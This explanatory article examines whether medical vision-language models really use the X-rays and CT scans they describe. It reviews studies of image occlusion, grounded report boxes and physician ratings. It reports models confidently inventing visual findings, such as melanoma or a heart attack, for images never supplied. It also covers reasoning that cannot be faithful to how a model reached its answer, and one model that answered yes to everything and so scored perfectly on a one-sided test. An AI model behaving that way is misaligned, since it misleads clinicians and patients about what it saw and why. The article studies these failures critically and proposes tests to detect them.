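A model can also write a detailed visual reason without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images, such as what type of fracture was visible on an X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With extra instructions like those researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

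The invented findings were often serious. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal results, and its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails inside a hospital's software, such a model might report a disease instead of asking for the image.

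Asadi's team then trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote reasons for its answers, some indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The model had relied on patterns in the questions. Its reasons were often plausible and clinically correct, but they could not have been faithful, because they described visual evidence that the model never had. A radiologist could compare one of those reasons with the X-ray, find it true and wrongly conclude that the model had detected the same opacity. Asadi and colleagues claim that a correct answer with a convincing reason doesn't show that a vision-language model used the image. They don't claim that these models never use images.

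### How a report gets its boxes

In grounded report generation, the model writes each finding with the coordinates of a bounding box. For example, it might write "opacity in the right lower lobe" and then four numbers for the edges of the box. On screen, the finding appears with a rectangle around part of the lung.

In one common design, the model produces the coordinates the same way it produces words. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a sequence of numerical features. The language model then writes the report one piece at a time, choosing each word or coordinate on the basis of the image features and everything it has written so far. It learns from reports in which experts have drawn a box for each finding, by reducing

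$$\text{loss}=-\sum_t \log p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1},\text{image}),$$

where $w_t$ is the next word or coordinate in the expert's version. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the expert's sentence and the expert's box. Nothing in it requires the sentence to depend on the part of the image inside the box.

If the model writes the sentence first, it then chooses a box to fit that sentence, so the box can't have influenced what it wrote. Suppose the model reports a pleural effusion because of a shortcut, such as a trace of the scanner used for very sick patients. It can still put the box at the base of the lung, because that is where effusions usually appear and where experts drew boxes in the training reports. If the patient does have an effusion, the sentence is true and the box may be accurate, but the prediction is unjustified.

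If the model wrote the coordinates first, the box could influence the sentence, but the model could still use the rest of the image. Other systems detect regions first and then write a sentence from each region's features. This ties the sentence more closely to the box, although those features can carry information from elsewhere on the X-ray, as the cells of a Grad-CAM map can.

As with heat maps, overlap with a radiologist's box therefore can't show what led the model to report a finding. To test that, researchers have to change the image.

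### Blacking out the region that matters

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models this way in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. The models answered yes-or-no questions about findings and did not draw boxes. For 452 questions where radiologists had already marked the finding's location, the team blacked out a marked region and counted how many correct answers changed. They also blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. In a separate test on more questions, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was the opposite.

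| Model | Changed when the marked region was black | Changed when another region was black | Changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 48.4% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 59.5% |

Blacking out the marked region had more effect than blacking out another region, so the models made some use of it. But at least two thirds of their correct answers stayed the same when the marked region was hidden. Even if Gemma-4-26B had drawn a perfect box around each of these regions, about 70 per cent of its correct answers would not have depended on what was in the box.

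Those answers may still have depended on the image. The classifier in the last row receives only the X-ray, so it has to use the image, and the swap affected it most. Yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3 per cent of its correct answers. It must often have used something outside the region, which could have been a shortcut or a genuine sign of the disease. Some X-rays also had a second marked region for the same finding, which stayed visible. When the team counted only findings with a single region, the share of changed answers rose to 37.6 per cent for Gemma-4-26B and fell to 13.3 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

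One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. It would have scored 100 per cent on the 452 questions with marked regions, because the finding was present in all of them. A test of grounded reports that uses only X-rays with the disease could reward the same behaviour.

A model's confidence did not reveal the problem either. The models that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it did not.

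Developers could apply the same test to a grounded report by blacking out the box the model drew for a sentence and running the model again. If the sentence disappears, but stays when a different area is hidden, the boxed region probably influenced it.

### Physicians' ratings of a box with a report

Physicians may like this combination whether or not the box explains the sentence. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 participants to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, as well as diagnoses with no explanation. They call all the participants physicians, but 15 per cent were medical students and only 12 per cent specialised in radiology. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for five of the nine conditions.

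| Format | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

The box with a report came first on all four questions. The other formats were a chatbot conversation and a chatbot or report combined with a box or heat map. Adding a box to a chatbot helped much less, so participants probably valued the familiar radiology report style as well as the box.

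Each format came with one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. With the box and report, 32 per cent of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent were partly false. It is unclear from the paper whether these shares include cases where the AI was correct. If they do, a participant who accepted every AI diagnosis would have been wrong half the time, so 32 per cent would be somewhat better.

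In Wagner and Schlippe's study, heat maps led to the most false diagnoses and had the lowest ratings for understandability and speed. Readers in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues also ranked heat maps last, but they accepted wrong advice less often with heat maps than with written reasons. Kayser's readers each judged 20 X-rays per format, while Wagner and Schlippe had only two diagnoses per format, so their results could depend mainly on which X-rays they chose. Their participants also never diagnosed the X-rays without AI, so the study can't show how many of the errors the AI caused.

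The explanations were examples assembled for the survey, not the output of a single working system. In one, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), but the report doesn't mention it and describes a small pneumothorax instead. A careful reader could notice this contradiction and question the diagnosis. A model that writes its diagnosis and report together would probably produce fewer such contradictions, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

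### What two radiologists' satisfaction can establish

In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a model that reads chest and abdominal CT scans and writes out its reasoning before a structured report. They trained it partly on recordings of radiologists talking through scans. Because such recordings were scarce, they also rewrote finished radiology reports as if a radiologist were reasoning towards them. Further training rewarded the model for naming the right abnormalities and keeping to the report format. The model learned to reason in a radiologist's style, but the rewards did not depend on whether the reasoning reflected how it reached its findings. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible explanation does not establish that the model reached its findings that way.

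Two radiologists with more than ten years of experience tried the model on ten scans. They first read each scan without AI. After a short distraction, they read it again with the model's reasoning and report, which they could copy and edit. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The reasoning includes correct statements about key observations | 4.75 |
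| The AI identified a relevant finding I initially missed | 2.60 |
| The AI's suggestions improved my final decision | 4.70 |
| The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions | 4.95 |

These ratings are good evidence that two experts found the text readable and largely in line with their own view of the scans, but much weaker evidence about errors. A radiologist misled by the AI would not know it and would rate the last statement just as highly. Finding out whether the AI misled these two would require comparing their reports from before and after its help with reference diagnoses.

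The second and third ratings are also hard to reconcile. The radiologists said they had missed nothing on their own, yet they agreed that the AI had improved their decisions. They may have meant that it improved the wording or made them more certain, though greater certainty helps patients only if the decisions are right.

Average reported time fell from 26.25 minutes without AI to 13.13 minutes with it. The reading with AI always came second, so the radiologists already knew the scan and had worked out their diagnosis. Some of the saving may be real, since editing a draft is usually faster than writing a report, but this design can't show how much. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and call the study preliminary.

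### More to check or more to believe

A written finding with a box gives a clinician a specific claim to test, which a heat map alone does not. If a model writes "opacity in the right lower lobe" and boxes an area that is clear, a radiologist can see the error in seconds. The physicians who checked GPT-4V's answers found many faults this way that they could not have found from a diagnosis alone.

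Kayser's readers did best with a written reason and a heat map that both fitted the AI's advice, but that result may not carry over to grounded reports. Kayser's text and maps came from different methods, so readers could take a disagreement between them as a warning. A grounded model is trained to draw the box that an expert would draw for the sentence it has just written, so agreement between the box and the sentence adds little evidence that the sentence is true.

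The added persuasion will matter most when something abnormal is visible but the model mislabels it. If a patient has bleeding in the lung and the model writes "pneumonia" with a box around the opacity, the box is accurate and the description fits the image, so the clinician can confirm everything except the diagnosis. The box should help clinicians catch false findings in normal tissue, provided they look inside it. If the model misses a finding, the report has no sentence or box for them to check.

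On this evidence, a hospital has good reason to want the box for finding and checking abnormalities, but not as proof of why the model reported them. Software is better placed than a clinician to test whether the box shows the model's reason. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study in which a system compared heart-imaging models' answers with their answers when the image was missing or the question was reworded. This eliminated descriptions of absent images without reducing diagnostic accuracy. A similar system could black out each box in a report and flag the sentences that stayed the same. A flagged finding could still be true, since the model might have used a genuine sign outside the box, but the radiologist would know not to treat the box as the model's reason.
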